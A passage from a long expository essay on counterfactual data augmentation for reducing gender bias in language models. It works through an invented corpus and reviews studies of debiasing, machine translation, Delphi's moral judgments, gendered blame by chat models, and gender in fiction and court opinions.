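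The 12 sentences about wives' wages are still there, but they now make up 1.2% of the sentences about women (12 of 1,000) instead of 6% (12 of 200). CDA has also added 12 sentences saying that husbands should keep their own wages, a right nobody disputed. Nothing in the resulting corpus would lead a model to connect the demand with wives in particular.

### A symmetry the corpus does not have

Developers of image classifiers often train them on shifted, flipped or rotated copies of photographs. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, explain mathematically why this helps, and their framework also fits the ideal swap. The transformations must form a mathematical group, which requires, among other things, that each can be reversed by a transformation in the group. The ideal swap $s$ meets this requirement because swapping a text twice restores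 the original.

If $L(\theta, x)$ is the penalty on text $x$ for a model with internal numbers $\theta$, then training on each text and its copy minimises the average of

$$\bar{L}(\theta, x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(\theta, x) + L(\theta, s(x))\big].$$

In practice, developers of image models pick a random transformation each time a photograph is used in training. Chen and colleagues show that each such training step lowers the same averaged penalty in expectation. CDS is nearly the same, but it decides at random only once whether to swap each document, and keeps the result throughout training.

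Their main results assume that the data already have the symmetry. A photograph of a cat shifted slightly to the left is still a photograph of a cat and about as likely to occur as the original. Under this assumption, averaging leaves the expected value of any estimate unchanged and reduces its variance, or at worst leaves it the same, so the model can learn more from a limited number of photographs.

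Developers use CDA for the opposite reason, because sentences about men and women differ. When the symmetry does not hold exactly, Chen and colleagues prove that averaging can shift an estimate, by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, W_1\big(f(gX), f(X)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the quantity to estimate, $g$ is a random choice between swapping a text and leaving it alone, and $W_1$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Let $f$ be 1 for a sentence that tells a woman to obey and 0 for any other. In the invented corpus, the average of $f$ falls 3 points, from 10% before CDA to 7% afterwards (140 of 2,000 sentences). This is the largest shift the theorem allows. The limit is the average of two distances, which are 0 for leaving texts alone and 6 points for swapping them, since swapping every sentence would lower the average of $f$ from 10% to 4%.

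Statisticians call such a shift bias, but users of CDA intend it. The theory therefore explains why augmentation makes image classifiers more accurate, but it gives no reason to think a swapped corpus describes the world better. The case for CDA must rest on the moral judgment that the two groups should appear on equal terms.

### Who sets the level

The 14% is much closer to the old figure for men than to the old figure for women because four-fifths of the sentences were about men:

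$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 14\%.$$

If 800 of the sentences had been about women and 200 about men, with the same percentages as before, CDA would have given 41% for both sexes. The two corpora contain the same attitudes to each sex and differ only in how often people wrote about each. In the original example, CDA lowers the figure for women so much because writers wrote little about them. A collection of advice books for wives would give a result closer to 41%, and a model trained on swapped copies of it would often associate obedience with both sexes.

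With more than two groups, the result is an average over all of them, again weighted by the number of texts about each. If only 2% of the texts are about one group, claims that writers make only about that group shrink to a fiftieth of their former share.

Averaging can also help women by giving them whatever men claimed for themselves. Suppose 80 of the sentences about men had said that a man should have the vote, and no sentence about women had said that a woman should. After CDA, 8% of the sentences about women would say so. The women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, made a similar change by hand in 1848 when it rewrote the American Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal". But the convention also protested that the law took a wife's wages from her, a grievance with no counterpart in the original.

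Swapping does not change the writers' shares. Men wrote 90% of the original sentences, so they also supplied the wording for 90% of the copies. CDA's result hardly depends on what the women wrote. If someone deleted all 100 of their sentences before the swap, the calls for obedience would come to 136 in 900, or 15% for each sex instead of 14%, and the gap would still close completely. Someone who only compared the sexes in the swapped corpus could not tell that women had contributed nothing to it.

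But deleting the women's sentences would reduce the wage claim's share to zero. The formula gives zero for any context that neither group had before the swap, regardless of why nobody wrote it down. A trained model can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, but it would have to generalise from other sentences, since the swap adds nothing to help it.

### Counting women's sentences more heavily

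Reweighting instead changes the balance of writers. The developer leaves every text unchanged but counts texts by under-represented writers more heavily, for example by multiplying the penalty for errors on those texts during training. For women's sentences to carry half the weight in the invented corpus, each one has to count nine times.

The sentences about men then have a total weight of $760 + 9 \times 40 = 1{,}120$, and those about women $140 + 9 \times 60 = 680$. Calls for obedience have a weight of $38 + 9 \times 2 = 56$ among the sentences about men (5%) and $98 + 9 \times 2 = 116$ among those about women (about 17%). The wage claim has a weight of 108 out of the 680 for sentences about women, or about 16%.

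| Treatment of the corpus | "Obey", about men | "Obey", about women | Own wages, about women | Share written by women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 6% | 10% |
| CDA | 14% | 14% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Reweighting | 5% | 17% | 16% | 50% |
| Reweighting, then CDA | 10% | 10% | 6% | 50% |
| Women's sentences deleted, then CDA | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Reweighting leaves a gap of 12 points because the corpus still contains the men's 98 demands that wives obey, so reweighting would look worse than CDA on a standard test of bias. But if fair authorship means that each sex writes half of the corpus, reweighting approximates it better. It also gives the wage claim 13 times the share that CDA does. Applying CDA to the reweighted corpus closes the remaining gap but dilutes the wage claim again.

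The example makes reweighting look better than it is by treating a few women as a reliable guide to all the others. The 16% figure depends on 12 sentences, and it would be about 9% if six of them had never been published.

### When a group wrote nothing

Survey researchers have studied the conditions under which reweighting works, because they face the same problem with people who do not answer. If young people are half as likely as others to respond, each young respondent counts double. In *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, Chen, Li and Wu (2018) estimate a population's average in this way as

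$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{\hat{N}} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}, \qquad \hat{N} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{\hat{\pi}_i},$$

where $S$ is the set of people who took part, $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the estimated probability that such a person takes part. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for the purpose, explains a respondent's weight as the number of people in the population whom he or she represents. In the invented corpus, $\hat{\pi}_i$ would be 1 for a man's sentence and 1/9 for a woman's.

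The estimate is valid only if, among people who share the characteristics known to the researchers, taking part is unrelated to the answer. For a corpus, this means that women who were published held the same opinions as similar women who were not. That is doubtful wherever publishers preferred women who agreed with them.

Even official statisticians cannot be sure of meeting this condition. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), which corrects for people missed by Uruguay's 2023 census, claims only to reduce the error, because the people missed may differ from those counted in ways that age, sex and region do not capture. Its method also relies on fairly trustworthy totals for the whole population, which nobody has for the sentences women would have written in the nineteenth century.

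A further condition, positivity, is that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part, so $\pi_i > 0$. If women had written nothing, there would be no sentences to multiply, and the weight $1/\pi_i$ would mean dividing by zero. Very small probabilities also cause trouble. If women had written only one of 1,000 sentences, it would have to count 999 times, and one woman's opinion would make up half of the weighted corpus. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) therefore assumes a minimum probability for everyone, but calls this an idealisation because most surveys include a few people who will never respond.

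The size of the error when positivity fails follows from a formula that Chen, Li and Wu give in a later paper, *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples* (2023):

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{\mu}) - \mu = W_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

Here $W_1$ is the share of the population that had no chance of taking part, $\mu_1$ is the average answer those people would have given, and $\mu_0$ is the average among everyone else. Suppose the aim is to reproduce the reweighted corpus, in which women write 79% of the sentences about women, but the only sentences available are by men. Of the men's sentences, 70% call for obedience, compared with 3% of those the women would have written. The error is $0.79 \times (70 - 3)$, or about 53 percentage points. In a real case, nobody could calculate this error, because $\mu_1$ depends on what the excluded people would have written.

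Whether reweighting can help depends on why people are missing. Chen and colleagues call undercoverage stochastic if the people who can be reached are something like a random draw from the population, and deterministic if some characteristic, such as having no internet access, shuts people out. A fire that destroys half of a library without regard to author causes something closer to stochastic undercoverage, and weights can still correct the imbalance in what remains. A rule that bars women from Parliament causes deterministic undercoverage. Developers could reweight British novels of the 1830s, since women wrote many of them, but not the speeches in nineteenth-century Hansard, since women gave none of them.

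One remedy Chen and colleagues give for deterministic undercoverage is to put the question directly to a random sample of the whole population. This is possible for groups whose members are alive and willing to write, but for the dead, statisticians can offer only more modest claims. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) cites Valliant's advice to exclude people who could not take part from the population under study. Hansard would then be evidence only of what men in Parliament said about women. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) warns that extending the results to people who had no chance of inclusion rests on subjective belief instead of empirical evidence.

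### Signs of gender that no list covers

The averaging formula assumes that the swap changes every sign of a person's group, which no word list does. Suppose that 150 of the 200 invented sentences about women mention sewing, including 80 of the 100 that call for obedience, and that no sentence about men mentions it. CDA leaves the word "sewing" unchanged. The new corpus therefore has 300 sentences that mention sewing, half of them about men, and 160 of the 300 (53%) call for obedience. Of the other 1,700 sentences, 120 (7%) do.

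A model trained on this corpus can learn that people who sew are expected to obey, but not that wives are expected to obey more than husbands. If the people who sew in the texts it later receives are mostly women, it will mostly apply the old norm to women.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues say that relying on predetermined lists fundamentally limits every method they compared, including CDA. A longer list would help with names and titles, but "sewing" has no obvious masculine partner. Someone would have to choose one, and do the same for every other activity, object and adjective that writers associated with women.

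### Guessing the context

The formula also assumes that each text has one correct counterpart. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) examines what happens when a text has several. Its result concerns a "context-guessing machine", meaning any person or program that picks the most likely explanation of how a text came about before altering it.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. They assume that a review's text depends on its content, whether the reviewer likes the product and whether the reviewer is being sarcastic, while its helpfulness depends only on the content. The classifier should therefore ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. They also assume that half of the reviewers like the product and 10% are sarcastic. Sincere reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively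 about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

Given a positive review, the machine concludes that the reviewer likes the product, which is true 90% of the time, and writes a negative counterpart. If the reviewer was sarcastic and disliked the product, the counterpart should be neutral, but the machine never writes a neutral one. The classifier therefore learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike and may still treat neutral ones differently.

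Mouli and colleagues prove that training a classifier on copies made by guessing does not, in general, guarantee that it ignores what it should ignore. Their proof is a counterexample, a small numerical causal model in which the guarantee fails. They do not measure how often the problem affects trained models.

In an ordinary gender swap, a word such as "she" often shows the gender of the person written about, but the writer's attitude is harder to determine. "A good wife obeys, naturally" may be sincere or sarcastic, and a word list treats both the same way. A sincere writer who believed that husbands should be in charge would probably have written about a husband's authority, not his obedience. The invented men call for obedience in 70% of their sentences about women and 5% of those about men, so they would not have written most of the 98 copies that begin "A husband should obey".

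This is harmless if the aim is only to make gender irrelevant to the model's predictions, but it matters if the copies are supposed to show what people would have written under other circumstances. Mouli and colleagues propose producing a counterpart for every likely context. To do this for the sentence about the good wife, someone would first have to work out who might have written it and what each of them thought about husbands.

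## Measured effects on stereotypes and moral judgments

No real swap or model is as good as the averaging formula assumes, so researchers have to train models and test them. Most of the gains described so far come from developers testing their own methods, as with FairBERTa and Context-CDA, and nearly all of these gains concern associations. Evidence about norms is scarcer and comes from quite different experiments.

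### CDA against other methods

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, applied five existing methods to BERT, GPT-2 and two other language models from 2018 and 2019. For CDA, they took a finished model and trained it further on Wikipedia sentences with gendered, racial and religious words swapped, so "church" could become "mosque".

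The dropout method also trains the model further on Wikipedia, but without swaps, and randomly switches off more of the network than usual at each step. SentenceDebias and INLP remove the part of the model's internal vectors that encodes gender or another attribute. Self-Debias changes only the output. It prompts the model to write something discriminatory, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the actual answer.

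The table shows part of the results. The SEAT figure is the average strength of the associations, so 0 is ideal. The StereoSet figure is the stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal.

| Model and method | SEAT, gender | SEAT, race | SEAT, religion | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.492 | 60.28 | 57.03 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.722 | 0.569 | 0.339 | 59.61 | 56.73 |
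| BERT, dropout | 0.765 | 0.554 | 0.377 | 60.66 | 57.07 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 0.113 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 62.65 | 58.90 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 0.480 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 64.02 | 57.31 |
| GPT-2, dropout | 0.476 | 0.162 | 0.134 | 63.35 | 57.50 |

On SEAT, CDA weakened GPT-2's racial and religious associations but strengthened its gender associations, which CDA was originally designed to weaken. This result may be partly due to the test. SEAT showed no significant gender bias in GPT-2 before CDA was applied, and Meade and colleagues doubt the test's reliability for that reason.

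In GPT-2, CDA and dropout moved the SEAT scores by nearly the same amount for all three attributes, although only CDA swapped any words. Both methods also trained the model further on Wikipedia, and that training probably caused most of the change. Training GPT-2 further on the same sentences, without swaps or extra dropout, would test this.

On StereoSet, CDA changed each of these scores by less than two points, and GPT-2's gender score got worse. Parihar and colleagues found that plain CDA improved GPT-2's score by about six points, so the effect on this benchmark seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

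Meade and colleagues conclude that Self-Debias worked best overall, but SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet the most, from 62.65 to 56.05. SentenceDebias also uses swapped text. It compares the model's vectors for a "he" sentence and its "she" copy, finds the direction in which such pairs differ, and removes that direction. On this test, using swapped text to find and remove the gender direction reduced the score more than training the model on swapped text did.

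Better bias scores often came with worse language modelling. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that chose between StereoSet's options at random would get the ideal bias score of 50. Even so, CDA is still a standard baseline for newer methods, as in *GRADIEND* (2025).

A good score on such tests is also weak evidence that the programs people build on a model are unbiased. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) compared bias scores for word embeddings with bias in the tasks that used them, and across hundreds of trained models found no correlation that held for every task and language. *How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle et al., 2023) found much the same for text classifiers built on language models. The methods it tested tended to hide gender information instead of removing it, and none consistently reduced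 the classifiers' bias when used alone.

### 388 handwritten sentences

Gender bias produces visible mistakes in translation. "Doctor" has no gender in English, but someone translating it into German has to choose between the masculine *Arzt* and the feminine *Ärztin*. In "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", a human translator would take "she" to be the doctor and write *Ärztin*, but a translation program may default to *Arzt*.

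Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, compared gender-swapped data with a small handwritten set. They took already trained models that translate English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, and trained them further on one set or the other.

The researchers built the swapped set from every English training sentence with a gendered word, about 2.1 million for German. They used a word list to swap the gendered words, translated the results with the existing program, and added the swapped sentences and their translations to the original data. The handwritten set has 388 sentences that follow one pattern, such as "The engineer finished her work", with a "his" and a "her" version for each of 194 professions. A program drafted the translations and people checked them.

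The table gives the percentage of test sentences in which the program gave the right gender to the person whom the pronoun refers to.

| Further training on | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Original gendered sentences | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Originals plus swapped copies | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| Handwritten sentences | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| Handwritten, no professions from the test | 71.2 | 64.1 | 56.5 |

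The second row is the kind of control that would have helped with Wikipedia. Compared with the unswapped sentences alone, adding swapped copies did better in German, about the same in Spanish, and worse in Hebrew. The handwritten sentences did far better in all three languages, even though they included none of the professions in the test.

Saunders and Byrne acknowledge that this was a rough form of CDA. The program that translated the swapped sentences had the bias they wanted to remove, so an English sentence about a female doctor could enter the training data with a masculine German translation. The test also favours the handwritten set, because both consist of short sentences about people with professions.

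Retraining on the handwritten sentences lowered general translation quality in German, measured by BLEU, from 42.7 to 40.8. Saunders and Byrne avoided this loss by using the original and retrained programs together. The original program translates the sentence, a list of word forms supplies versions of that translation with other gender endings, and the retrained program chooses among them. This method got 74.5% of the German test sentences right and kept BLEU at 42.7.

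The 388 sentences worked because they were balanced and correct in both languages. A swapped set with equally reliable translations might have done as well, so this result does not show that fair authorship works better than swapping. The sentences also contain little that depends on fair authorship, since each states only that someone in a given profession finished their work, and none expresses anyone's point of view.

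### Delphi and the rights of 213 groups

Research on norms needs models whose moral judgments can be compared with a standard. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents one called Delphi, which takes a description of an everyday situation and returns a judgment. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

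Delphi was trained on 1.7 million examples of crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations, taken from existing datasets. On new examples of the same kind, its answers matched human judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-3's answers matched 60.2% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty.

To test whether Delphi treated groups equally, Jiang and colleagues paired each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing about 8,000 sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". They counted every disagreement as evidence of bias, though some may have been failures to understand the sentence. They then repeated the test with "should have" in place of "have".

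They also tried to reduce social bias in Delphi in two ways. From the start, its training data included social media posts that crowdworkers had labeled as offensive or not, so that Delphi would learn to give negative judgments of remarks like "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women". Later they selected 78,131 questions, most of them about gender, race or other identities, that the public had submitted to an online demo of Delphi. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they disagreed. Training on these roughly 200,000 extra judgments produced Delphi+.

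The table shows the percentage of sentences about rights with which each model disagreed.

| Identities | Delphi, "have" | Delphi, "should have" | Delphi+, "have" | Delphi+, "should have" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07 | 1.21 | 2.02 | 1.01 |
| Country of origin | 1.81 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Nationality | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

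Delphi's overall error rate of 1.30% corresponds to about 105 sentences. Delphi+, which was trained on the extra judgments, made about 55 errors, while changing "have" to "should have" reduced Delphi's errors to about 15 without retraining. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a claim about how the world treats poor people, and many of Delphi's errors probably come from the second reading. Some errors remained under either wording, including some about homeless people and people from North Korea. With the "have" wording, Delphi+ also had a higher error rate than Delphi on religion (0.44% compared with 0.22%).

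Neither attempt to fortify Delphi used swapped examples. Jiang and colleagues did alter their training data automatically, but by negating rules, turning statements into questions, adding context and varying the grammar. The test itself comes closest to a swap, since it changes the group and keeps the right the same. Delphi+ therefore shows that new human judgments about the relevant groups can reduce this kind of bias, but not whether swapped copies of the old judgments would have done the same.

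### The objection that Delphi prescribes

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people think is wrong, whether or not they are right. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a reply to the first version of the Delphi paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that Delphi cannot be merely descriptive. A survey can show that people disagree, but Delphi turns their conflicting judgments into one answer for any situation it receives. They argue that this answer is a norm because it concerns how people ought to act, whatever the model's builders intended.

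They also object to averaging moral opinions. In a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, the average guess at an ox's weight came close to the truth, which could be checked by weighing the ox. A majority's moral opinion can't be checked in any comparable way, and majorities in parts of Europe still hold prejudices against Roma people. Slavery ended and acceptance of gay people grew because dissenters argued against the accepted norm, and nobody can argue with a model in that way or hold it to account.

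In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad" and say that their approach concerns the first. That fairly describes how they trained Delphi, but its answers take the second form. Anyone who asks it for advice, or uses it to control another system, will treat its output as a norm. They and their critics are closer on what to do about shared prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers' opinions need correction by principles of justice, and cite the philosopher John Rawls for the view that ethics must work from both people's judgments and general principles.

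The objection to averaging also applies to CDA, which combines what writers said about different groups, much as Delphi's training combines the opinions of many judges. Swapping the groups in Delphi's training examples would spread the crowd's disapproval of one group across all of them. The judgments would become more equal, but they would still be the crowd's, and dissenting opinions would be no more common than before.

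### Blame in gender-swapped disputes

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* uses swaps to test the moral judgments of chat models. It draws on 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each post has a narrator and one other party, and at least 70% of the forum's users had agreed on a verdict.

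GPT-4o rewrote every post in four versions: a man in conflict with a man, a man with a woman, a woman with a man, and a woman with a woman. Four models then gave a verdict on each version. A verdict counts as blame if the model finds the narrator at fault, either alone or together with everyone else. For each model $i$ stands for a post and $j$ for a version of it in the regression

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{blame}_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N_{ij} + \beta_2 C_{ij} + \beta_3 N_{ij}C_{ij} + u_i,$$

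where $N$ is 1 if the narrator is a woman and $C$ is 1 if the other party is. The term $u_i$ allows each post its own starting level of blame. The table gives the share of narrators blamed in each version, then the factors $e^{\beta_1}$ and $e^{\beta_2}$ by which a female narrator or a female other party multiplies the odds of blame.

| Model | Man, man | Man, woman | Woman, man | Woman, woman | Female narrator | Female other party |
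|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

(The narrator comes first in each pair.)

GPT-5 mini blames men more often when the other party is a woman, with the rate rising from 14% to 23%. The odds ratio of 9.2 describes the change in odds for a single post, not the change in this overall rate. It would raise a 50% chance of blame to about 90%, and a 1% chance to about 8%. Most posts are so clear that the verdict stays the same. Changing one party's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman.

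The study's phrase "not just leniency" refers to two separate tendencies that favour women. The models blame a female narrator slightly less than a male one for the same conduct, which is leniency. They also blame the narrator more when the conduct affects a woman, and this effect is much larger. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to repay the rent and debt. With a male narrator and a boyfriend, all four models found no fault. When the boyfriend was changed to a girlfriend, three of the four blamed the narrator, although GPT-5 mini's explanation was that both partners were at fault.

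In the study, the models also rated the other party on several scales from 1 to 10. They rated women as more sympathetic, more reasonable and more in need of protection than men in the same position, and as having less control over the situation. The differences were about half a point or less. This pattern fits what psychologists call benevolent sexism, an attitude that idealises women and treats them as dependent. A test for hostile statements about women would not detect it, nor would a test like Delphi's, which covers only whether women have the same rights.

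Some of the effect may come from changing the kind of couple. Turning a husband and wife into two men makes the post about a same-sex relationship, which could itself affect the verdict. Without the romantic posts, a female other party still raised the odds of blame in all four models, but only by factors of about 2.1 to 4.2. In an audit of 50 rewrites, the narrator's intended gender was clear in 92% and the other party's in 100%, so the test may slightly understate leniency towards female narrators.

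### Human verdicts on the same forum

Models might have learned this pattern from people. In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) studied how users of the same forum judge real, unaltered posts. Across 33,421 posts, male narrators had 2.21 times the odds of being blamed that female narrators had. Roughly 31% of the men and 17% of the women were blamed.

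Users might be harder on men, or men might be readier to post stories in which they behaved badly. To separate these explanations, Betti and colleagues paired posts by men with similar posts by women, and calculated

$$\text{SATT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_i(M) - Y_i(F)\big),$$

where $Y_i(M)$ is 1 if users blamed the man in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y_i(F)$ is the same for the woman. One step in the matching needed a model that guesses the narrator's gender from the story. To stop it from relying on phrases like "my wife", they swapped the gendered words in each post with a probability of 50% during training, much as CDS does with documents.

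Users did not differ significantly in how often they blamed men and women under the strictest matching. With a looser limit, which gave 699 pairs, they blamed men 6 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 2 to 10). Most of this gap came from one topic, "friendship and relationships". Raters then read 100 of the pairs and found only 63 similar. The gap was 3 points and not significant in the similar pairs, but 30 points in the others. Betti and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from poor matches and that users judge men and women alike.

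The paper's title overstates this evidence. For the similar pairs, the confidence interval runs from −10 to 16 points, which is consistent with a substantial bias in either direction. The chat models blamed male narrators only 1 to 2 points more often than female ones, and this sample is too small to detect a difference of that size in people.

Betti and colleagues also did not measure the effect of the other party's gender, which mattered most in the chat models. This effect may explain their exception. In posts about relationships, most male narrators presumably have a female partner, so users who judge conduct towards women more harshly would appear to be harder on men. Collecting human verdicts on all four versions of rewritten posts could test this.

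If Betti and colleagues are right, a model can learn from a corpus to associate men with blame even though the people who wrote the verdicts treated men and women alike. The association would come from which stories people chose to post. CDA would correct it by duplicating every post with the genders swapped and the verdict kept, which would make the blame rate 22% for both sexes.

### Equal judgments and better rules

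A model can treat two groups equally and still apply a bad rule to both. For example, after the swap, the invented marriage corpus contained as many instructions for husbands to obey as for wives.

In principle, CDA could remove the inequality that the blame study found. Suppose the blame rate is $a$ when both parties are men, a female narrator changes it by $n$, and a female other party changes it by $c$. If these effects simply add up, the rates for the four versions are:

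- man with man: $a$
- man with woman: $a + c$
- woman with man: $a + n$
- woman with woman: $a + n + c$

Swapping every gendered word turns the first version into the last and the second into the third. If the corpus contains equal numbers of each, both pairs average $a + (n + c)/2$, so all four versions have the same rate. The measured rates fit this almost exactly. For GPT-5 mini, 14% and 21% average 17.5%, and 23% and 13% average 18%. A model trained on GPT-5 mini's verdicts plus swapped copies should therefore blame about 18% of narrators in every version.

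But this calculation doesn't show that 18% is the right rate, or that the model blames the right 18%. The model could reach equal verdicts by taking harm to men as seriously as it now takes harm to women, or by taking harm to women less seriously. CDA produces a result somewhere between the two, with no principled basis for where it falls.

In some posts, Llama excused the narrator when the other party was a man but blamed the narrator when the other party was a woman. Forum users had blamed 44% of the original narrators in these posts, compared with 17% in posts where Llama's verdict did not change. The stricter verdict therefore matched the community's in many of these cases. Averaging would make the model fairer between men and women but move it away from the human verdict on some of these posts.

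A swap test cannot detect a bad rule that a model applies to everyone. A model that denied every group the right to own property would give the same answer for all 213 identities, so it would pass. Delphi's test would count 213 errors, because its right answers come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not from the model or its corpus. Any test of whether a model has learned a better rule needs an outside standard like this, and people will disagree about which one to use.

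None of the studies in this section trained a model on swapped text and then tested its moral rules. Meade et al. and Saunders and Byrne trained models on swapped text but measured associations and translation errors. The Delphi and Reddit studies measured moral judgments but did not use swapped text to change them.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute with a small model. Researchers could train one copy further on advice columns and sermons, and another on the same texts with gender swaps. They would then compare how much each copy's verdicts depend on gender, and how often each agrees with a rule that names no group, such as "One spouse should obey the other". CDA should make the verdicts depend less on gender but leave agreement with such rules roughly unchanged, because swapping doesn't alter a sentence that has no group words.

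## How texts differ when the writers differ

Since CDA never changes the writer, the best evidence of what it leaves out comes from comparing texts by different writers. How much a swapped corpus loses by containing mostly men's sentences depends on how differently women wrote.

### Novels and amateur fiction

Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, examined 104,000 works of fiction, most of them from HathiTrust and published between 1780 and 2007. A program called BookNLP found the named characters in each book, grouped names for the same person (such as "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet"), and inferred gender from names and titles. It then collected the words attached to each character, including adjectives, verbs for the character's actions and nouns for what the character possesses, as in "her spirits". The share of these words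 attached to women measures how much space women get in a book. The measure excludes first-person narrators because "I" doesn't indicate gender.

Women get between a quarter and a third of this space in books by men, and close to half in books by women. The gap between male and female writers hardly changed in two centuries.

Over the same period, the share of fiction titles written by women fell from about half in 1850 to about a quarter in 1950. To check that this was not just a change in what libraries bought, Underwood and colleagues sampled four years of listings in *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine. Only 56% of the fiction in the sample was in HathiTrust, but the decline in the sample was, if anything, steeper. One explanation they consider is that men took up novel-writing as its status rose, while women found other careers, including writing non-fiction. If fair authorship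 means equal access, any part of the decline that came from women finding better options was not unfair.

These figures give a rough idea of how authorship affects who appears in a text. Suppose women get 30% of the space in books by men and 50% in books by women. If women write a quarter of the books, female characters get

$$0.25 \times 50\% + 0.75 \times 30\% = 35\%$$

of the space overall. If women write half the books, the figure is 40%. CDA would raise it to 50% without adding a single female author, so on this measure a swapped corpus is more equal than an evenly authored one. The estimate assumes that men and women would have kept their habits under fairer conditions, which is doubtful. Between 1850 and 1960, female characters lost space even in books by women.

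Underwood and colleagues also tested how differently writers describe men and women. They trained classifiers to guess a character's gender from the words attached to that character, after removing giveaways such as "boyhood" and "husband". Accuracy fell from about 76% in the mid-nineteenth century to about 66% in the early twenty-first. Accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points lower for characters created by women than for those created by men. A perfect swap would reduce accuracy to 50%, no better than chance, so by this measure women's fiction was much closer to men's fiction than to perfectly swapped text.

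The content differed too. Women tended to use "conscience", "busy" and "endeavoured" for their female characters, whereas men tended to use these words for male characters. The object of the verb "marry" was often a man in books by women and a woman in books by men. A swap can imitate this kind of difference because it turns "he married her" into "she married him".

Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016), in *Shirtless and Dangerous*, found even less difference between male and female writers. They analysed 1.8 billion words from Wattpad, a website where amateurs publish stories. Of the writers whose gender was known, 46% were women. For each common verb and adjective, they calculated the ratio between its use with male characters and its use with female characters. Male and female writers both tended to have male characters smirk and punch, and female characters giggle and whimper. The ratios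 for the two groups of writers had a correlation of 0.98. A classifier that tried to guess a writer's gender from the stereotypes in a story was right 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Women on Wattpad used male pronouns 1.25 times as often as female ones, compared with 1.23 times for men, so the women did not give more space to female characters either. This seems to contradict the finding about novels, but first-person narration may explain part of it. If many young women write romances in which a girl tells the story and a boy is the love interest, a count of "he" and "she" will include the boy but leave out the girl when she calls herself "I".

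The correlation of 0.98 also makes the two groups look more alike than a reader might find them, because it compares averages over hundreds of thousands of stories, in which most individual differences cancel out. Underwood and colleagues compared the predictions of models trained on separate samples of characters. Predictions from models of men's books and models of women's books correlated at 0.55. But the correlation was only 0.67 between two models of men's books and 0.59 between two models of women's books, so much of the disagreement had nothing to do with the author's sex.

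Both studies count words attached to characters, which leaves out most of a story. Fast and colleagues point out that a woman who dies leading a rebellion is very different from a submissive beauty who dies, but both count as a woman dying.

### Court opinions

Women wrote much of English fiction even when they wrote almost no law. In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) examined 6.7 million American state court decisions going back about three centuries. She sorted sentences by whether they contained male or female pronouns and first names, and used a statistical test to find the 250 words most typical of each group. The men's list contained all the words for employment, and the women's list contained all the words for family. No legal terms were associated with women. Apart from pronouns and legal terms, "office" was the most masculine word and "husband" the most feminine.

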